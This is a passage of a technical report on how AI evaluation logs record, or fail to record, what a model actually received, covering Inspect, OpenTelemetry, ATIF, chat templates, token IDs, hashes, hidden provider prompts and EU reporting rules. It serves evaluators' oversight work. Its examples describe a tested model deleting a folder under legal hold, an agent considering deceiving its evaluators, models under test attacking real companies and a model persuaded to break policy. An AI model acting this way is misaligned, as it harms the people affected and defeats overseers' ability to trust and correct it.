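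Evaluators can change some of Inspect's settings, including time and token limits, while a test is running. Since July 2026, the log has recorded when each change was made, who made it, and the old and new values. The settings at the top of the log are the ones the test started with, so readers have to apply the recorded changes to work out which settings were in effect later.

People can also edit the log afterwards. If an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score and records who changed it and why. Labels and other descriptive data have a similar history. But UK AISI describes how to load a log in Python, change any part of it and save it again. Someone could change a system prompt this way without adding anything to the edit history. The history therefore helps readers follow honest corrections, but it does not prove that the messages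 are original.

### Other log formats

The LM Evaluation Harness mostly runs tests with a single answer per question, so its logs are simpler. Its `--log_samples` option saves each test item with the text the harness passed to the model and the model's answer. When the harness runs an open model itself and applies the chat template, this text is the rendered prompt, which Inspect would not normally have. The file does not contain the token IDs. When a provider runs the model, it applies its own template after the harness has saved the text.

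OpenTelemetry is a general standard for recording what software does, which companies use to monitor their applications. It represents each operation, such as a model call, as a "span" with named fields. By default, these fields include the model's name and the number of input and output tokens, but not the prompt or the answer. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring company, recording this text is optional because it often contains personal information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes the system instructions optional, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for tool definitions. A default trace of the file-server test would therefore include the number of input tokens in a call, say 900, but not the payroll rule or the request to free up space.

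Where the text is stored depends on the version of OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls. Early versions recorded each message as a separate event. Version 1.37 replaced these events with three fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages, because the events were hard to search, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The system field holds instructions that the software sent separately from the conversation, so a reader looking for the payroll rule may have to check both that field and the input messages. The fields may change again, as OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as under development.

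Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, uses the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, or ATIF. Harbor is the software that runs these tests, and its guide, *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, lists optional fields for the token IDs of both the prompt and the answer. The developers added the fields for answer IDs first, for reinforcement learning, and those for prompt IDs in the next version.

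Since these fields are optional, using the format does not guarantee an exact record. Harbor's validation program checks the numbering of steps, the dates and the links between tool calls and results, but it accepts a file without any token IDs. The Go programming language project has published two sample files. One lists the prompt's token IDs, although these run 100, 101, 102 and so on, so they are evidently made up for testing. The other gives only token counts for its steps, but it marks the point where the agent summarised its earlier conversation, which helps a reader work out what the model could still see.

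ATIF also divides a run into steps, and a step need not correspond to one model call. The field list in Go (2026) includes an optional count of the model calls for each step and an optional flag for steps copied from earlier context. Without the flag, a reader might count the same command twice. A single field for tool definitions covers the whole run. If the agent gained a tool halfway through, a reader could not tell from this field when the model first received the tool's definition.

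### What gets lost in conversion

People often read logs in a different program from the one that created them, and converting between formats can remove information. Docent, Transluce's tool for exploring transcripts, can import Inspect logs. According to Transluce, the importer turns each Inspect sample (one attempt at a test item) into one Docent run, converts the sample's messages, and copies the scores, the expected answer and descriptive data such as the task and model names.

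This description does not include Inspect's events. Transluce says the conversion is usually easy because the two message formats are so similar, which is fair as a description of the messages. But if the importer works as described, the separate input of each model call and any raw requests remain only in the Inspect file. In the legal-hold example, a Docent user would see the notice and then the deletion, with nothing to show that the notice had left the model's input in between. The user would need to check the Inspect log before concluding that the model ignored the notice.

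Losing information is more serious when the converted log becomes the input to a new run. Harbor can load an earlier conversation into an agent, which then continues from there. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* explains that an agent's own session file loads without loss, but only into the same agent. An ATIF file can move a conversation between agents, such as from Claude Code to Codex, but the conversion may leave out system messages, images and details specific to the first agent. If the payroll rule was in the system message, Codex could continue the file-server task without receiving the rule. An evaluator comparing the two agents from the same point might then conclude that Codex is less careful. Neither method restores the files on the server, so they may also differ from what the agent's conversation describes.

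Conversion can also add things. Phoenix, a trace viewer from Arize, turns the text from OpenTelemetry's separate field for system instructions into a system message at the start of the input. This is convenient to read and keeps the wording, but the view no longer shows that the software sent the instructions separately.

Two logs in the same format can therefore still mean different things. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found this problem when they surveyed 90 studies for *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. One system they describe, FOAP, uses a language model to convert logs into a common format and keeps the original events alongside. This seems sensible for any conversion, since readers can then check the converted version against the original.

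### What a reader can infer from a log

Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging using ten criteria. Three concern where the logging software observes the agent: over a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, or in messages between agents. Five concern what it records: the agents' identities and changing state, the inputs and results, measurements such as time and token use, any visible reasoning, and the permissions that applied. The last two concern how it collects the information, either through code built into the agent software or by intercepting data as it passes to another system.

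These criteria are useful for choosing a tool, but they don't distinguish between the five layers of input. A log with the evaluator's original messages and a log with the complete rendered prompt would both meet the criterion for inputs and results. A tool can therefore do well in the comparison without recording exactly what the model received.

How a tool collects its data affects whether its record matches what the model received. Code inside a scaffold may record a message before another part of the scaffold changes it. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, instead reads the traffic between an agent and its model from outside the agent program, so it can capture the request after the scaffold has finished editing it. However, intercepted data usually contains less information about which agent acted and why, and only a few approaches combine both methods. Neither method can observe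 what a provider adds on its own servers.

Wang and colleagues also found that fewer approaches record reasoning and permissions than record ordinary inputs and outputs. Some tools try to fill such gaps afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. The reconstruction might help an evaluator decide which runs to investigate, but it is not evidence of the model's actual reasoning.

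A typical Inspect log made with default settings is good evidence of what the agent did and which results came back. Its model-call entries also show whether the payroll rule was among the messages Inspect prepared for a given step. They cannot show whether the provider passed the rule on unchanged, kept the model's earlier reasoning, or added instructions of its own. If the log contains no system message, the reader can conclude only that Inspect did not prepare one.

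A published message history that omits the separate calls can show that the model once read a notice of a rule. To support an accusation that the model knowingly broke that rule, readers would also need the input to the call in which it did so.

The table shows which layers each tool or format stores. "On request" means someone has to turn on an option or fill in an optional field.

| Tool or format | Evaluator's messages | Messages after the scaffold's edits | API request | Rendered prompt | Token IDs |
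|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | By default | By default, for each call | First five calls per model and all errors; the rest on request | Only if the evaluator writes it | Only if the evaluator supplies them or the server returns them in a saved response |
| LM Evaluation Harness | On request | On request, as the text passed to the model | No complete copy | On request, for open models it runs itself | No |
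| OpenTelemetry | No separate copy | On request | Model name by default; instructions and tools on request | No | No, only token counts |
| ATIF | By default, as steps | Partly, with no separate message list for each call | Partly, on request | No | On request |
| Docent, from an Inspect log | Within the message history | Not in the described import | Not in the described import | No | No |

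## What a complete record contains and how to check it

None of these tools saves every layer by default. An evaluator who runs an open model can still assemble an exact record by combining the API request from the harness, the rendered prompt and token IDs from the server, and the template and tokenizer from the model's publisher. The record needs one entry for each model call.

### The fields for one call

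The input token IDs alone would make the record exact. The other fields help a reader trace a fault to its source and check the fields against one another. A hash, which appears in several rows, is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any character of the file changes.

| Field | What to store | A fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The data as sent, including headers | A header from one request that also affects others |
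| Response | The data as received, before any parsing | A parser that discards a valid tool call |
| Model and server | Name requested, name returned, version of the server software | An old model name that now leads to a newer model |
| Template and tokenizer | Both files, their hashes and the engine that ran the template | A template that changed halfway through a test |
| Rendered prompt | The full text | A default system prompt, or a missing marker |
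| Token IDs | Input and output | Retokenization drift, or a control token that became ordinary text |
| Tool definitions | The evaluator's version and the model's version | A parameter that the tool does not have |
| Tool results | The full result and the shortened one | A warning in the part the harness cut |
| Files | The original, and the data, type and size as sent | An image too small to read |
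| Edits to the history | What changed, before which call, and which software did it | A rule that left the input before the model broke it |
| Settings | Values requested, sent and applied | Reasoning that stayed on after the evaluator chose "none" |

Inspect had several of these faults until UK AISI corrected them in October 2026. When Inspect sent requests in batches, a header that switched on an experimental feature for one request could apply to the others too. When it ran models through Hugging Face's software, simultaneous requests all used the first request's model and settings, even if they specified different ones. An evaluator comparing two temperatures might have measured the same one twice, and only a record of the settings actually applied would have shown the error.

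Tool definitions had a similar problem. If a developer wrote a tool in Python with a catch-all for extra arguments, the definition listed "args" and "kwargs" as required parameters. A model that filled them with nonsense would have looked confused. Files sent to Google could carry the wrong type label, taken from an earlier upload with the same contents.

Providers can also redirect a model's name to a different model. According to the same changelog, DeepSeek's retired name "deepseek-v4-flash" now points to V4.1 Flash, so an evaluator who repeats an old test using that name will test a different model.

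### One call filled in

Suppose the file-server test runs gpt-oss-120b on a server the evaluator controls, and the model deletes the "archive" folder with its thirty-first command. In the example entry for that call, the three token IDs come from the real gpt-oss format, everything else is made up, and the hashes are shortened. The entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call | Run 7, call 31, 14 November 2026, 09:42:17 UTC |
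| Request and response | Saved in full, hashes 7ac1… and d20f… |
| Model and server | gpt-oss-120b requested and returned; vLLM 0.11.0 |
| Template and tokenizer | Files saved, hashes c07d… and 88af… |
| Settings requested | Reasoning effort medium, no temperature |
| Settings applied | Reasoning effort medium, temperature 1.0 |
| Tool definitions | One command tool, hash 41d9…, same as in call 1 |
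| Latest tool result | 120,000 bytes in full, 16,384 bytes as sent |
| Files | None |
| Edits before this call | Edit 1 cleared old reasoning; edit 2 cleared the results of calls 1 to 27 |
| Rendered prompt | Saved in full, hash e3b7… |
| Input token IDs | 41,207 IDs, from 200006 to 173781 |
| Output token IDs | 212 IDs, ending in 200012 |
| Action | Command to delete the folder "archive" |

Call 5 returned the legal hold notice, so edit 2 removed it from the input. A reader can confirm this by searching the rendered prompt for "Legal hold", which would also find any copy the model had made in a later command. If the search finds nothing, the model deleted the folder without the notice in its input.

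The entry also shows that the model received only about a seventh of the latest file listing, so it may not have known about every file. The evaluator didn't set a temperature, and the server applied 1.0.

### Storage and edits to the history

Each input repeats most of the one before it. If every call adds d tokens to the conversation, the first input has d tokens, the second has 2d, and the input to call T has Td. Storing every input whole therefore takes

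d + 2d + … + Td = dT(T + 1)/2

tokens, whereas storing only the additions takes dT. For a run of 200 calls that each add 500 tokens, the totals are:

500 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 10,050,000

500 × 200 = 100,000

At four bytes per token ID, that is about 40 megabytes per run compared with 0.4. A test with 1,000 such runs would need 40 gigabytes or 0.4 gigabytes. Even the larger amount fits on a laptop, so storage is a weak reason for not keeping token IDs. A single screenshot can take up more space than all the added tokens of a run.

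The saving in this example is a factor of 100.5, or (T + 1)/2. UK AISI reports a factor of ten for typical agent tests in Inspect, and much more for longer ones. The formula gives ten for a run of 19 calls, but Inspect's figure covers whole log files, including entries that don't repeat, and comes partly from better compression.

Laminar, a company that makes monitoring software for agents, stores each message once and replaces every input with a list of hashes. It reports that this cuts storage by a factor of five to ten on realistic runs and close to fifty on a programming run with 50 turns. The formula gives 25.5 for 50 calls because it assumes the text grows steadily. If most of the text is there from the start, as with a very long system prompt, the factor can approach the number of calls.

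Joining the recorded additions gives the right input only if the earlier history never changes. According to LMSYS, the training system Miles makes sure of this by never altering an earlier message, never encoding old text again, and using modified chat templates that keep old reasoning instead of deleting it. A safety evaluator who copied this method would have a simpler log, but would be testing the model with reasoning that is normally deleted from its input.

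Evaluators who want to test the usual setup therefore have to log each edit as an event. Suppose the harness in the run of 200 calls clears 40,000 tokens of old tool results just before call 121. The model then receives 20,500 tokens, but a reader who counts only the additions would rebuild an input of 60,500. The rebuilt inputs for calls 121 through 200 would all be 40,000 tokens too long.

The event should record what the software removed, what it put in place, and which call came next. Edit compaction in Inspect can run several times and clears more each time, so every round needs its own event. For a summary, the event should include its text and the software version. In September 2026, UK AISI changed Inspect's summaries to preserve security-relevant constraints from earlier in the conversation. A ban on opening the payroll folder might therefore survive compaction in a run made after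 this update but not in an earlier one.

Software can also make unintended edits. Until late October 2026, one of Inspect's compaction settings could duplicate the task prompt. To detect such edits, the evaluator can save a hash of the complete input at each call. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 200 calls take 6,400 bytes. If the input rebuilt from the log has a different hash, the log is missing an edit.

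### What a hash proves

If two evaluators have the same cryptographic hash for a template, they have the same template, because in practice nobody can construct two different files with the same hash. Some evaluation tools already record hashes. For example, a 2024 results file on Hugging Face has fields for the chat template and its hash, and for hashes of the system prompt and the test items. It is sensible to keep the template as well as the hash, because nobody can reconstruct the template from its hash.

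A matching template does not guarantee a matching prompt. The Llama template that reads the computer's clock has the same hash every day but writes the current date into the prompt. The hash of a file on disk also does not prove that the server used that file. A hash of the rendered prompt or the token IDs avoids both problems, provided the evaluator computes it from what the server processed.

An exact record also needs hashes of the data as sent. Laminar puts the fields of each message into a standard order before hashing, so two messages that differ only in field order get the same hash. This is useful for finding duplicates, but a chat template may copy a tool definition with its fields in the order they arrive, in which case the model receives different tokens.

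A hash of a short text can reveal the text. Anyone could find a hidden date line by hashing every date of the year and comparing the results with the original hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a commitment, which combines the text with a random value. The published commitment reveals nothing about the text, and whoever published it cannot later present a different text as the original. An evaluator who wants to keep test items secret could publish a commitment to them before the test and show the items to an auditor afterwards.

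If a hash is stored beside the log, someone who can change both can hide an edit. To make edits detectable, the evaluator can include the hash of each entry in the next entry and send the final hash to an outside party when the run ends. Any later change to the log would then produce a different final hash. A matching hash shows that the log has not changed since the run ended, but the log could still be wrong if, for example, the harness recorded the wrong prompt.

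### Rebuilding the token sequence

The most direct check is to rebuild the model's input from the stored messages and compare it with the token IDs from the server. Comparing them ID by ID would raise too many alarms, because retokenization drift changes the IDs but not the text. Miles has a program called TokenSeqComparator that separates such differences from real faults. LMSYS describes the procedure:

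1. Apply the chat template to the message list and tokenize the result.
2. Split the rebuilt sequence and the stored one at the control tokens that mark the boundaries of messages.
3. Check that both have the same control tokens in the same order.
4. Decode the pieces in between and compare them as text.
5. For each difference, check whether the piece came from the model or from somewhere else.

Miles allows differences in the model's own messages, since models do not always write in the template's exact form. All other text and all control tokens must match.

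| Difference between stored and rebuilt input | Result in Miles |
|---|---|
| "having" in different tokens | Passes, because the text is the same |
| An extra space in a tool call the model wrote | Logged as non-critical |
| A line missing from a tool result | Fault |
| A payroll rule that is in only one of them | Fault |
| An extra marker between two messages | Fault |

A safety evaluator should be stricter than Miles about text the model wrote. Llama 3.1's template, for example, drops any sentence that accompanies a tool call. If the stored tokens contain such a sentence and the rebuilt ones don't, Miles would log the difference as non-critical, though it could matter a great deal for a verdict. When replaying from the middle of an answer, even a different split of "having" into tokens matters. Evaluators also need to compare the input to each call, using the messages after any edits, whereas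 Miles makes one comparison after each run.

This check does not require running the model again. The service described in vLLM's *Renderer APIs* applies the template and the tokenizer on a computer without a graphics processor. It can also be the first stage of a real test. In vLLM's diagram of that process, the service turns the request into token IDs, a separate program runs the model on them, and a last stage turns the output IDs into an ordinary response. An evaluator who saves the IDs after the first stage has the model's actual input and does not need to reconstruct it.

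Some hosting companies offer part of this. FriendliAI's *Dedicated Chat Render* describes a request that returns the rendered prompt for a list of messages. The evaluator has to include the same tools as in the test. Because this request is separate from the test, the result shows what the service would send to the model at the time of the request.

Comparing the stored and rebuilt token sequences cannot reveal an error in the template itself, because both sequences would contain it. For example, the first published template for Kimi K2 left out all earlier tool calls, but the two sequences would still have matched exactly.

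### Sending a fixed test set

Comparing the model's behaviour with reference results can expose a faulty template. Moonshot AI released six tests for this, called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with its model Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had often reported strange benchmark scores, and many of these came from wrong settings for how the server chooses tokens. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other providers.

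| Test | What it involves | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with particular settings | A server that does not enforce the required settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, takes five minutes | Broken image processing |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Faults in how the server prepares images |
| AIME2025 | Competition maths with long answers | Cache faults, and damage from compressing the model |
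| K2VV ToolCall | Conversations in which the model may call a tool | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form |
| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent | Faults that appear over a whole agent run |

Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, such as 98.4 percent on AIME2025, along with the settings it used. It allowed up to 98,304 tokens per answer on that test, so a server that cuts answers off much earlier should score noticeably lower. Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot has not released the programming test because it depends on a separate environment for running code.

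EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents another version of the tool-calling test, which sends 2,000 fixed requests to a provider and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's service. In one sample, the user chats about a wallpaper image while two web tools are available. Moonshot's service answered in text, so a provider loses points if its copy of the model calls a tool.

The main score, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the model made:

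F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

EvalScope gives an F1 of 0.73 as a rough pass mark. vLLM's first test of Kimi K2 had 248 calls against the official 1,286, so its F1 could not have been higher than 0.32. After the repairs, precision was 82 percent and recall 85 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.84. That would pass, although about a quarter of the calls were still invalid. Evaluators therefore also need to check whether the calls are valid, which EvalScope reports as a separate score.

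Even a reference set can change before it reaches the model. A few old messages in Moonshot's original data contain broken JSON, and EvalScope's software repairs the JSON when it loads the file. For those samples, the provider's model and Moonshot's may have received different input.

OpenAI recommends checking a gpt-oss implementation in two stages. First, a short script sends requests that call for a tool and checks whether the model picked the right one and whether the response has the right structure. The implementation should produce no invalid requests and score over 90 percent on both pass@k and pass^k. Usually, pass@k means that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all of them to succeed. With five attempts, a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time would score almost 100 percent on pass@k but only 77 percent on pass^k. This makes pass^k better at exposing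 a fault that affects only some requests.

OpenAI calls the script a smoke test that does not guarantee an accurate implementation. In the second stage, the evaluator runs benchmarks in mathematics, science and health and compares the scores with OpenAI's. If the scores are similar and the first stage succeeded, the implementation is likely correct.

These sets measure skill and tool use, so they could miss a fault that mainly changes refusals. An evaluator can add some safety items, run them on a trusted local copy of the model, and compare the results with the provider's. A closed model has no local copy, but the evaluator can still run the same items at the start and end of a long test to check whether anything changed in between.

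More sensitive comparisons look at individual tokens. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random seed. This can detect heavy compression of the model within 300 output tokens, as well as sampling errors and simulated bugs. Hidden instructions should also cause a mismatch, though the paper's abstract does not mention them.

A very small change in the prompt can alter the result of a statistical test on a model's text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined methods for detecting whether a provider has secretly swapped the model. One of them, Model Equality Testing, compares many text completions with reference completions. The researchers kept five small models unchanged and added a system message consisting of a single space. The test reported a different model for three of the five.

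These are false alarms for someone looking for swapped models, but they are correct for an evaluator who wants to know whether the input changed. The researchers' own method checks only which of several equivalent tools a model picks, and it raised one false alarm in 15 trials with three different system messages. So if the text test raises an alarm and the tool test doesn't, a changed prompt is more likely than a different model.

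### Subtracting token counts

Providers report how many input tokens they processed. The field is called `prompt_tokens` or `input_tokens`, depending on the interface. An evaluator who has the model's official template and tokenizer can use this number to look for added text:

1. Apply the official template to a very short message and count the tokens.
2. Send the same message to the provider several times and note the reported number.
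3. Subtract the evaluator's own count from the provider's.
4. Repeat this with a longer message. If the difference is positive and stays the same, the provider probably adds a fixed piece of text.

Wang and colleagues did this for 75 open models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. For 44 percent of the models, the reported count differed from the official template's. Most of these differences were negative or irregular, but nine models had a constant surplus: 25 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, 12 for Mixtral 8x22B, 7 for Gemma 3n, 6 for Hunyuan A13B and one for each of the other five. The count for a tenth model, Llama Guard 4, varied from call to call and was too high on average. This would fit a provider that adds text to only some requests, which is the hardest case to notice in a test's average score.

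Wang and colleagues describe all nine surpluses as signs of hidden prompts, which seems too strong. One extra token is more likely to be a repeated marker or a line break than an instruction. The largest surplus, from the provider of Llama 3.2 3B, may also be harmless. The researchers had removed Llama's automatic date lines from their own count because a provider may legitimately leave them out. Those lines and the markers around them come to about 25 tokens, so the provider may have been using Meta's official template.

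Equal token counts do not prove that the input was the same, because additions and cuts can cancel out. Moonshot's compact tool descriptions shortened one request by 56 tokens, and a hidden instruction of the same length would have made the counts equal. A provider can also replace one text with another of the same length. Wang and colleagues compared four models with local copies. The token counts matched exactly, but Model Equality Testing still found a difference in three of the models. The cause could have been the prompt, the model or the server's arithmetic.

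With a closed model, the evaluator has no official template for the subtraction. OpenAI lets users get the exact input token count for a request before sending it, including the tokens that mark roles and boundaries. OpenAI's help pages note that a plain-text count omits these tokens. The exact count is therefore always higher, and the difference combines ordinary markers with any added instructions. The output token count is also weak evidence of hidden reasoning, because it can exceed the number of tokens in the visible text even when the model did not reason.

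Changes in the token count over time are more informative. In one of Anthropic's examples, a four-word system prompt and a two-word greeting come to 14 tokens. If the same request came to 60 a week later, the evaluator would know that something had changed, but not what. The comparison works only within one model, because newer Claude models split text differently, which produces roughly 30 percent more tokens. The counting service also rejects some requests, including those that use Anthropic's web search.

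The billed token count may leave out text the provider added, which is the text the evaluator is looking for. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Token counting* said that counts might include tokens the company had added automatically, and that customers did not pay for them. A bill could therefore match the evaluator's own count even if the company had added text.

All these numbers also come from the provider. *Token Inflation* (2026) points out that the same company runs the model, counts the tokens and writes the bill, and that existing audits check only a substitute for the true count. One such audit, *CoIn* (2025), uses a tree of hashes to check how many hidden reasoning tokens a provider generated, and detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7 percent. Both papers concern providers that overcharge by reporting too many tokens, whereas a provider that wanted to hide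 an instruction would report too few and lose money on each call.

### What only the provider can supply

Evaluators outside a closed provider cannot recover the exact wording of an instruction the provider adds. They can ask the model for it, but they cannot confirm the answer. They also cannot determine which template the provider applied, whether it removed old reasoning, what an encrypted summary contains, or whether the server used the requested settings.

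The simplest solution would be for providers to return the input token IDs, as vLLM can. A provider that wants to keep its instructions secret could instead return a version label for its hidden prompt, template and model with each response. The evaluator could then tell whether the hidden text stayed the same throughout a test and, if it changed, separate the earlier calls from the later ones.

A provider could also return a cryptographic commitment to the complete input for each call and keep the input itself for an agreed period. After a serious incident, a trusted body such as UK AISI could ask to see the input and check it against the commitment. This check would catch a provider that later substituted a more flattering prompt, but not one that committed to a false prompt from the start.

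*IMMACULATE* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of cheating in a related setting, where a provider might secretly run a cheaper model. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends a commitment to values from the computation along with every answer. An auditor sends requests like an ordinary customer, then reveals who they are and demands a mathematical proof for those calls. The provider does not know which calls the auditor will pick, so it has to record all of them honestly. The extra storage is about one kilobyte per token. To cover hidden instructions, the commitment would also have to include the input.

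*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) comes closer to what evaluators need. In its design, a signed statement ties together the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output. The statement contains only hashes of the inputs, so it doesn't have to reveal them. A different system prompt presented later would not match the signature. The statement is only as reliable as the environment that signs it, so outsiders would need a reason to trust that environment.

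Until providers offer something like this, evaluators should write "unknown" in any field they can't fill for a closed model. If they leave the system prompt field empty, for example, readers may think the model had no system prompt.

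## What rules and reporting standards require

The main European and international documents on AI testing call for records of model inputs, but a readable transcript would usually satisfy them. The strictest is an EU code for companies that develop the most advanced models.

### Five samples for the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing it is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance in their own way. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for GPAI models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future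 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs", such as completions or trajectories (records of an agent's steps). The company must also include any trajectory that matters for understanding a risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

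The Code doesn't define "inputs", so a message list would probably satisfy it. In the file-server test, a company could submit five transcripts with the payroll rule at the top, even if the chat template had removed the rule before the model received it. This is a missed opportunity, because a company testing its own model has the rendered prompts and token IDs that outside evaluators usually lack. The AI Office could request these along with further samples, but the Code doesn't require companies to submit inputs in that form.

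Five samples are also too few to expose a fault that affects only some runs. If the rule is missing from 10 percent of the runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples comes from a faulty run is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the AI Office would need 29 samples. If the fault affects 1 percent of the runs, five samples would include a faulty one only about 5 percent of the time, and the AI Office would need 299. Even then, it could recognise the fault only if the samples showed the input after the step that caused it.

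The Model Report must also include the system prompt, which the Code defines as instructions, guidelines and context that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". This seems to cover the date that OpenAI gives GPT-5, but not text that a service adds during a run, such as Anthropic's token countdown. The Code also refers to a single system prompt, although a model may receive different ones in an app, through an API and with particular tools. A company could therefore submit the prompt from its app and leave out the one its model received during the tests.

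The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety measures. Outside researchers therefore have no right to see the five samples.

Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This requirement does not explicitly include the logs, but a company that deletes them could not supply more samples later, so keeping them for the same period would be wise.

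The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same input data, code and conditions. An exact record would be strong evidence of this, but the Code also accepts weaker evidence, such as use of a public API. A public API lets others send the same request, but the hidden prompt, the date or the default settings may have changed since the original test.

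### Guidance for evaluators

Evaluators outside these companies have more detailed guidance, all of it voluntary. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, published *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, "including model inputs, outputs, and environment interactions", and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their code, and settings such as prompt templates.

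For log analysis, the network refers readers to Dubois and colleagues, who describe model inputs as user messages, prompts and instructions. By that description, a default Inspect log would meet most of this advice, though "model inputs" could literally mean token IDs. "Prompt templates" could also mean two things, either the chat template or only the wording the evaluator puts around each question.

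The network does warn that a faulty chat template can change a model's behaviour in ways that average scores may not reveal. To catch this, it recommends running a small exploratory set of questions, starting with two to five, and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. Two to five questions are far too few to catch such a fault reliably. With the mangled tool calls described earlier, gpt-oss-120b solved 42 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with OpenAI's 62 percent. On five such problems, the faulty set-up would still solve three or more about 35 percent of the time, and a sound one would solve two or fewer about 28 percent of the time. Many safety tests also have no published score to compare with. Reading the rendered prompt for one question would be quicker and would show a missing marker.

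The guide covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to break a model's safeguards, including automated refusal tests. The file-server test is outside its scope because it tests both an agent and how that agent tends to behave. The network adds that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, and the advice on logs clearly does.

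The guide builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented this draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 as preliminary practices for voluntary use. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment, on measuring how much AI helps people do a task.

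| Document | What it asks for | Who has to follow it | Least detailed record that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, samples | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation | Companies that sign | Message list |
| EU Code, system prompt | The system prompt | Companies that sign | Text of one prompt |
| EU Code, incidents | The inputs that contributed to a serious incident | Companies that sign | Message list |
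| Network's guide | Full logs with model inputs, versions and settings | Nobody | Message list for each call, with settings |

### Rules for models in use

The incident rule in the table mainly covers models already in use. After a serious incident, a company that has signed the Code must analyse the cause, including "the inputs used". It must send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but this need not contain the analysis. It must send the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and then keep the documentation for at least five years.

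The European Commission's Code lists "privacy-preserving logging" only as one example of how companies might monitor a model, and doesn't require them to log every conversation in case something goes wrong. Companies report on incidents "to the best of their knowledge", so a company that doesn't have the exact input can say so.

The duty to report serious incidents can also apply to tests, because it covers a model's whole life cycle. The examples of serious incidents include cyberattacks, so an event like those of July 2026, in which models under test attacked real companies, could qualify if the harm was serious enough. The developer would then have to explain which inputs contributed, whereas for an ordinary test it only has to provide samples. Nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong, so the developer would need to have saved the input for every run.

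### The case for releasing logs

Kirgis and colleagues want logs to become a normal part of publishing a result. They argue that a score alone cannot show whether a model is capable, whether it would be useful in practice, or whether it reached its result safely. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

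Their main evidence comes from the customer-service test in which half of the tasks were faulty. The researchers measured how often 13 models solved the same task five times out of five. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs showed that customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy roughly four times as often.

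Kirgis and colleagues think evaluators often skip this work because it takes time and money and nobody holds them to account. They recommend common log formats, better tools, a public list of known problems with each benchmark, and rules for redaction and controlled access. They also recommend that developers who publish test results release the logs, with restrictions where necessary. CAISI has also called for shared practices and tools for reviewing transcripts.

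Mavrin's work on gpt-oss, which started from failed tool calls in the logs of a public leaderboard, shows what outsiders can do with published logs. But outsiders can only find faults in the layers that the logs record. The leaderboard's logs would not have shown where in the prompt the server put the tool definitions. A common log format has the same limitation if its fields for rendered prompts and token IDs are optional.

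Dubois and colleagues say that before judging a run, a log analyst should know the task, the model's settings, the scaffold, the available tools, and everything the agent had in its context, including error messages. They summarise this information for their hacking test in a short table. The table mentions that the agents had a system prompt but doesn't give its wording, which a reader would need to judge a refusal.

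The researchers also recommend removing incomplete runs before the analysis. The evaluator should still keep the original logs, because a run may be incomplete due to the fault an investigator is looking for. To save tokens, the researchers suggest giving the model that grades a transcript only some of the messages, such as the last ten. In a forty-step run of the file-server test, the last ten messages would not include the payroll rule, so the grader could not tell that the model had broken it. In their own study of refusals, the researchers gave the grader the entire transcript.

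The grader is also a language model, so its chat template or provider can change its input. An exact record of the tested model's input is therefore incomplete evidence when the verdict depends on a grader. The network advises evaluators to keep the grader's logs, and Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, instructions and decision.

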